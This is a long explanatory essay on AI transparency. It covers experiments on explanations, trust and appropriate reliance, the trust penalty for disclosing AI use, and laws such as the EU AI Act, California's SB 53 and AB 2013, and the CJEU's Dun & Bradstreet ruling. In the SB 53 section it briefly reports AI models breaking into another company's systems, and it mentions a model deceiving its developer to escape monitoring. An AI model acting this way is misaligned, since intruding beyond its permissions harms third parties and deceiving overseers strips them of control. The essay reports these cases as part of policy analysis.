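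In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) found a similar split with their program for rating the emotional tone of writing. They first observed 12 students. One who had seen only the overall score found the program confusing and inaccurate, but made excuses for its mistakes after seeing how it had coloured each word. Another had already formed a theory of how the program worked, and began to doubt that theory when the colours appeared.

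The researchers then asked 41 people to write about an emotional experience, and measured how far the program's score differed from each writer's own view of the text. Among people who saw only the score, ratings of the program's accuracy fell sharply as the mismatch grew (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who saw coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18, which could easily be due to chance. According to the published regression, the colours lowered the accuracy rating by about 1.4 points when the program agreed exactly with the writer, and raised it by about 1.8 points when the two differed by three points.

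Springer and Whittaker's explanation is that details help people who have no working theory of a system and unsettle people who already have one. Their evidence for this is mainly what participants said. The regression used the mismatch in scores, which doesn't establish whether someone had a working theory, because a person can have a clear theory of a program that misjudges their text.

The colours may also have made people's judgements more sensible. The program's scores are off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, so it deserves neither the highest rating nor the lowest, and one good or bad score is weak evidence of its overall quality. One writer noticed that the program had treated "I was not thrilled" as positive because of the word "thrilled". That was a good reason to trust it less, even for someone whose overall score happened to be right.

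These experiments used short explanations on a screen, so they don't show whether a developer's published documents raise trust. To test that, researchers could extend the system card experiment described above by recording how often each group followed the chatbot's advice over several weeks. They should report the results separately for people the chatbot had recently disappointed, since the average could hide opposite effects.

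### Trust without understanding

If disclosure builds trust through understanding, an explanation that conveys nothing shouldn't raise trust. Kizilcec's experiment can't test this, because one of the four questions in the trust score asked how well learners understood the grading.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, measured trust and understanding in several ways. They studied Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for the best settings of a machine by trying some, estimating how others would perform, and choosing what to try next. The 213 participants had to boil simulated eggs perfectly by adjusting settings that an AI system had recommended. Each person cooked three eggs with the recommendations alone, then three with an explanation of which settings to change. Each saw the explanation in one of three formats,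 a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, with 71 people in each group.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 29% | 54% |
| Total trust score | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Understanding and predictability (part of the trust questionnaire, 1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| "I was able to understand the AI recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| "I was able to understand how the egg cooking machine works" (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |

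Trust rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the rise was significant for all three formats. The questionnaire's subscale for understanding and predictability didn't change, but people agreed more strongly with two separate statements that they understood. Whether understanding improved therefore depends on which self-ratings one uses, and the study didn't include a quiz to check them.

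The explanations always came second, when participants had had more practice. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to prevent people from reusing the same settings, but no group cooked all six eggs without explanations. Scores for familiarity with such systems rose, as they might with practice. Scores for people's general tendency to trust automation also rose, though a few explanations about cooking eggs should hardly affect that tendency.

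The explanations also contained better advice. For the ostrich egg, the AI recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8 when the correct value was 0.7, and the explanation included advice to try between 0.6 and 0.7. People may have trusted the system more because it had become more useful. That increase in trust would be warranted, but it wouldn't depend on understanding how the system worked.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with a real explanation, no explanation, or a *placebic* one, which sounds like a reason but conveys no information. Placebic and real explanations led to similar levels of trust. With about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that they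 work equally well. But Springer and Whittaker cite related findings, including that people may rate even random output as moderately accurate, and that fake controls made users more satisfied with a news feed.

Understanding can also improve without a change in trust. In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the interfaces that raised quiz scores had no significant effect on trust. *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers*, a University of the Bundeswehr Munich announcement of a review of 107 experiments, says that researchers still lack a clear account of how explanations, users' perceptions and real outcomes are connected.

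A larger version of Eiband's experiment could test whether disclosure raises trust by improving understanding. Researchers would compare a real disclosure with an empty one of the same length, tone and appearance, and quiz everyone on how the system behaves. If both raised trust equally, understanding could not be the reason. If only the real one raised trust, researchers would still need to rule out other causes, such as people liking useful advice. They could do this by giving everyone the same document and teaching a randomly chosen half how to interpret it.

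### Does reliance follow accuracy?

People's decisions are better evidence of warranted trust than their trust ratings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes *appropriate reliance* as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. A person who accepts all advice from an accurate system may make good decisions on average but is not relying on it appropriately.

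Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied 240 people who judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system. The system combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice only about 38% to 40% of the time, with or without explanations. Explanations made their decisions more accurate because most of the advice was correct, but didn't make them better at spotting mistakes.

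Some participants could also see what the system had concluded from the photographs and the specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, seeing them made no difference. The information was accurate, but it increased participants' trust without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues had deliberately chosen cars for which the system was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement did not justify extra confidence. In real systems it may well do so, and relying more on the advice when the conclusions agree could then be useful.

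Explanations also improve people's performance only slightly across many studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people classified cases. People given AI predictions with explanations did about half a standard deviation better than people with no help, but only 0.09 of a standard deviation better than people given predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A difference of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

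Even this may overstate the effect, which was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. These figures measure performance rather than reliance, but explanations that regularly helped people catch errors should have improved performance more than this.

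*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right from wrong. In other research it describes, explanations did help people decide when to delegate a task, by showing where the model's reasoning differed from their own. The red warning about the unusual apartment probably helped for a similar reason.

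To find out whether a disclosure makes trust more warranted, researchers have to vary the quality of the system as well as the disclosure. They could use a good model and a deliberately weakened version of it, with a truthful document about each. The quantity to measure is

(*G*₁ − *B*₁) − (*G*₀ − *B*₀)

where *G* and *B* are the rates at which people follow the good and the bad model, with disclosure (1) and without it (0). In the clinic example, the reassuring leaflet scores (80 − 80) − (70 − 70) = 0 points, and the informative one scores (90 − 50) − (70 − 70) = 40 points.

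Such an experiment needs four times as many people as a simple comparison of two groups to detect an effect of the same size. Comparing two differences doubles the variance, so each group must be twice as large, and there are four groups instead of two.

### Admitting the use of AI

Much of the recent evidence that transparency lowers trust concerns simple notices that someone has used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments testing whether people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. Those who disclosed included professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds, and they were trusted less in every experiment.

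The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed the use of AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The effect was similar whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and rewording the disclosure did not remove it. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

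The experiments measured trust in the person or organisation using AI, and participants received no account of the AI's design, data or performance, so the results don't show that publishing a model card would reduce trust in a model. Research on labels for online content also concerns notice. A review published by the Social Science Research Council found that labels modestly reduce the perceived credibility of content on average, but the effect varies widely with medium, design and context.

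Schilke and Reimann later traced the loss of trust to a belief that people should do such work themselves (*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, 2026). When someone admits to using AI, others see the work as less typical of how people do the job, the person as less committed, and the result as less authentic.

### Two readings of a fall in trust

When trust falls after a disclosure, transparency may have failed, or it may have revealed a good reason to trust less. Suppose a professor has a chatbot grade essays and never checks the grades. Students who trust the professor less after learning about the AI have good reason to. Another professor might test the chatbot against past grades and reread every borderline essay. If both give the same one-line notice, students can't tell them apart, and the careful professor may lose as much trust as the careless one. The notice is accessible and intelligible,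 but it isn't assessable in O'Neill's sense. A fuller account of how each professor used the AI could restore trust in the careful one, though students would still need some reason to believe the account.

Schilke and Reimann see the fall in trust mainly as a problem, because it can penalise honest people even when the quality of their work is the same. This is a good reason to think some of the fall is unwarranted. But people can care about more than quality. A client who pays for hand-drawn illustrations can legitimately complain about receiving generated ones, however good they look.

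The experiments also compare people who disclose AI use with people who say nothing, and silence is weak evidence that someone isn't using AI. Schilke and Reimann cite surveys finding that 20% to 40% of Americans regularly used AI at work. Part of the trust gap may therefore come from too much trust in people who stay silent, rather than too little in those who disclose.

The same applies to developers. If a company publishes a worrying test result and loses customers, those customers may have made a sound decision about that company. But if they move to a competitor whose model is just as risky and whose tests remain secret, they are no safer. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that interpretable models can enable distrust as well as trust. A fall in trust counts against a disclosure only if the system deserved that trust.

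### What developers gain from reassuring people

Even a warranted fall in trust is costly for whoever made the disclosure. Suppose that admitting an awkward fact costs a company *d* points of trust, and that if the company hides it, there is a probability *p* that someone else will reveal it, at a cost of *e* points. A company that cares only about trust does better on average by hiding the fact whenever

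*p* × *e* < *d*

Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party reduces trust more than admitting to AI use does. But a company can still keep more trust on average by concealing its use. If admission lowers trust by 18 points and exposure lowers it by 30, the company loses less on average by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below 60%.

Schilke and Reimann describe this choice for individuals in an essay on a University of Arizona website, and say it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common. They warn elsewhere that the penalty could encourage concealment and fall mainly on people who follow the rules. Giving auditors deeper access would raise *p* for developers and make honesty more attractive to them.

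Economists, however, have an argument that competition alone would lead good companies to disclose. Suppose three lenders have models that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and customers assume that any lender that doesn't publish its accuracy is average. The best lender gains by publishing. Customers then know that the other two average 75%, so the second lender gains by publishing too, and customers can work out that the last one is the worst.

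This works only if customers notice when a company doesn't disclose something, believe the figures it does publish and interpret them correctly. These conditions often don't hold for AI. For example, many of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed didn't know whether independent audits of their tool were available, and a company gains little from an audit its customers don't know about.

Developers also have an incentive to choose disclosures for their effect on trust. A designer who used Kizilcec's results to gain trust would tell learners that an algorithm corrects for unfair graders and leave out the raw grades that might make them doubt it. If Eiband's result holds more widely, the explanation might not need any real content. A company could produce such a disclosure without intending to deceive anyone, by testing several versions on customers and keeping the one with the highest trust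 ratings.

Judging disclosures by whether people rely more on better systems would remove the reward for empty reassurance, but few companies have a commercial reason to evaluate their own products this way. It is easier to decide in advance what must be disclosed. A developer that has agreed to publish its error rate on a standard test, whatever the result, can't drop the figure later because customers found it worrying.

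## What laws and standards count as transparency

Legislatures can make that choice for developers by deciding what every company must publish. They can also require companies to notify people, admit inspectors or explain decisions, and legal texts call all of these "transparency". A recital (a non-binding explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act describes transparency as allowing traceability and explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with AI, and informing *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, of its capabilities and limitations. A company can't learn much about what it must do from a definition that broad, so it helps to sort the laws by the duties they impose.

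### Three official definitions

NIST, the US standards agency, defines transparency in its 2023 risk framework by how much information people can get about an AI system they interact with and about what it produces, whether or not they realise that they are dealing with one. The lender in the earlier example could satisfy this by putting its fact sheet online. NIST adds that meaningful transparency fits the information to people's roles and knowledge, but its definition doesn't depend on whether anyone learns from the information.

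Comprehension plays a larger part in the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. It calls for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" to foster a general understanding of AI systems and let people challenge outputs that harm them. In its commentary, the OECD accepts that transparency has several meanings. It lists disclosing the use of AI first, then enabling people to understand how a system is developed, trained and operated. It generally excludes source code and proprietary datasets, partly because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

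The OECD asks organisations to explain the factors behind an output only "where feasible and useful". Its commentary warns that requiring explanations can make some systems less accurate, because developers may have to limit the variables to a number people can follow. It also warns that the cost may fall hardest on small companies.

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines transparency separately for systems and organisations. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. An organisation is transparent if it communicates its activities and decisions to them in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable way. Under these definitions, people should be able to understand what an organisation does, but not necessarily how its AI system works.

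If the lender published a good fact sheet about its neural network, the network could count as transparent under NIST's definition and the ISO/IEC definition for systems. It would meet the OECD's principle only if applicants could also use the information to challenge a refusal.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, includes duties concerning disclosure, access and comprehension that start at different times. Many of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring and recruitment, were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them.

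| Provision | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models document them and publish a summary of the training content | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Article 50 | Providers and deployers tell people about certain uses of AI | August 2026 |
| Articles 91 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose models give the European Commission documents and access on request | August 2026 |
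| Article 13 | Providers design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the outputs | December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the best-known disclosure law for the most powerful models, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect their weights and respond to incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight.

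Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The report doesn't have to describe the model's architecture, training data or computing resources, so a company could score zero in those areas of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and still comply.

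Companies can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any large developer, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

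A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises binding, but gives companies a reason to promise less, because the law lists the topics a framework must cover without setting a safety standard for each.

California's other law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), part of a database of AI laws, lists 12 items:

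- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points
- whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
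- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Six of the 12 items begin with "whether", and a developer can answer most of those with one word. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether the chatbot Grok was trained on one of their drawings. The summary may give them a source and a collection period to investigate, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

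The wording gives developers a lot of discretion. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" summary, provide a compliance mechanism or address trade secrets. The state may still be able to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, a possibility that Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) examine in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*.

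Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn AB 2013. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company bases its challenge on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech, property and due process. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The order didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI's appeal was heard on November 18, and the court had published no decision by November 28.

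Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California defends AB 2013 partly on the grounds that it helps consumers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting the law, similarly argues that disclosure lets people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Few end-users know of system cards, so few are likely to read a data summary. The law makes more sense as a source of leads for copyright holders, journalists and researchers.

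The EU's Article 53 also requires a public summary of training content. Unlike AB 2013, the Commission's template requires large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. An illustrator could at least check the list for the site that hosts their portfolio. Most of the technical documentation required under Article 53 is not public, but regulators can request it, and companies that build products on a model receive a shorter version.

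### Early evidence from the states

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring the Act closer to California's law, take effect in January 2027, and give the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites these laws and Illinois's S.B. 315 as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

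Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law's definition of a reportable incident may explain why. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally has to reach the catastrophic threshold. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

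The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may exclude even more. If most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that, as Kaplan wrote, most of them need no transparency report under SB 53. This assumes Kaplan's figures include fine-tuning and later training, which the law counts. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could keep its models below the threshold. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition and consider whether outsiders can verify which models it covers.

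Nobody outside the government can yet judge how well incident reporting works. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's first summary of them isn't due until 2027.

The fullest assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Singer and colleagues describe the law, which is based on principles set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues call the law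 a critical first step, but want California to develop its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so not all of them are disinterested.

The law relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives officials and independent evaluators no right to inspect a model. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. California has since begun to address this with new laws that the governor's office describes as the first US standards for independent audits of AI, as CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

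*Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to start with publication requirements, because a duty to report risk assessments can still apply when companies change how they build models. But these requirements are less reassuring if their definitions exclude the incidents and models that people most want to know about.

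In September 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators proposed a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A federal statute could extend duties similar to those in California's SB 53 to the whole country. It could also replace California's duties with weaker ones, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

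### Notice and inspection

Article 50 of the AI Act mainly requires notice. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated content in a form that software can detect, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Companies whose generative systems were on the market before August 2026 had until December to add the markings.

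The rule on chatbots covers only direct interaction, so it is little help to a loan applicant who deals with a bank employee. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, but the EU has postponed this requirement. For now the applicant has to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to tell people when they make fully automated decisions with significant effects.

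The EU gives regulators stronger rights of access than it gives independent evaluators. Under a voluntary code, evaluators should receive "appropriate" access, and the levels AL1 to AL3 are one proposal for defining "appropriate". The Commission can demand documents from a provider of general-purpose models and evaluate the models through an interface or by examining the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Data protection authorities can also obtain all the information they need for their work, and their staff must keep confidential information secret. These powers can make a system more transparent to regulators without making it more transparent to the public.

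### The right to understand a decision

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. These requirements protect the loan officer using a system more than the applicant. Article 86 gives people subject to certain high-risk decisions, such as loan applicants, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. The postponement seems to leave Article 86 in force from August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system start later, so the article's effect until those rules apply is uncertain.

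The GDPR is the more useful law for now because it has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) lets people obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and Article 12(1) requires organisations to provide it concisely and intelligibly, in clear and plain language. Legal scholars long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital. The EU's highest court settled much of the dispute in February 2025.

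### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it didn't have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", but not whether details such as her age or address had raised or lowered the score.

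In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The ruling became final, but the agency still gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application, saying the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and Vienna's administrative court had to work out exactly what the agency should disclose.

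The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to check, because the score the agency had given her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal of a €10 contract.

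The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens if it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

The judges began with the wording, which differs between the EU's languages. The Dutch version of the GDPR describes the information as useful and the Romanian as relevant, while the English "meaningful" can suggest that it is intelligible or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right. People are entitled to contest an automated decision and express their point of view, but they can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

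In the Court's view, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The organisation must describe the process so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, even if the calculation is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could tell its applicant that a debt ratio of 0.2 instead of 0.3 would have led to approval.

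The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that merely communicating "an algorithm" isn't enough, but the judgment refers more narrowly to a *complex* formula. A lender whose formula has only three coefficients might therefore comply by giving the applicant the formula and a plain explanation. The words "actually applied" also mean that a lender could fail the test if it explained its neural network by describing a simpler imitation that gave different reasons from the original.

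If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much CK receives. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law rules this out because the interests must be weighed case by case.

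CK may therefore receive an explanation she can understand (comprehension), while a judge who can check that it is true examines the formula she can't see (access).

The right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. An earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA made this harder by holding that producing a score can count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. French law goes further for public bodies, which since 2016 have had to explain on request how an algorithm contributed to a decision about someone, including the weight given to each factor, even when an official made the final choice.

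### Can anyone enforce a duty to be understood?

CK's experience is good evidence for sceptics. She won a final ruling in 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her. The City of Vienna and the federal court disagreed about whether the same few sentences were an adequate explanation. Understanding also depends on the reader. It would be unfair to fine a company because a customer didn't read past the first line of an excellent explanation.

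A duty to be understood could also encourage simple but misleading explanations, since these are often the easiest to follow. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that someone harmed by an algorithm usually wants action rather than an explanation, and that audits might do more to prevent the harm.

The law can regulate what an explanation contains instead of whether the reader understands it. US lenders must give rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and it isn't enough to say that someone failed to reach a qualifying score. A regulator can check this by reading the letter. The EU's Court of Justice has similarly ruled out bare formulas and exhaustive descriptions. It suggested telling applicants how different personal data would have changed the result. An inspector can easily verify such an explanation by changing the applicant's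 debt ratio, for example, and running the model again to see whether the result changes.

Regulators can test comprehension directly too. EU law requires drug companies to consult patients on the leaflets that come with medicines. In the usual test, 20 people answer questions about a leaflet, and it passes if at least 16 of them can find and understand each answer. If 90% of the public can find and understand a given answer, the leaflet has about a 96% chance of passing on that question. If only 70% can, it still has about a 24% chance, and a company that could run the test three times without changing the text would have about a 56% chance of passing at least once. Regulators would therefore need a larger sample or a limit on retests, both of which are ordinary parts of test design.

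A credit agency could test its standard explanation in the same way, by asking volunteers which changes would have reversed a refusal. This would show that people like CK can generally understand the explanation, though it wouldn't prove that she did. Regulators would have to check separately that the explanation was true, because readers can understand a false one too.

These methods work because they concern one decision and their questions have known answers. They would not work for a duty to make a frontier model itself understandable, because nobody could write the correct answers for such a test. Article 13 avoids this problem by referring to a system's *output*. A regulator could show loan officers a mixture of sound and faulty scores and measure how often they relied on each kind. If they relied on both equally often, the provider would struggle to argue that the officers could interpret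 the output, however clear the instructions were.

Edwards and Veale are right that an explanation doesn't compensate anyone. But CK needed one to find out whether the agency had made a mistake and, if so, to contest it. The next customer in her position should have an easier time, because an authority can now reject "equal weighting" without first asking an expert to specify the formula.
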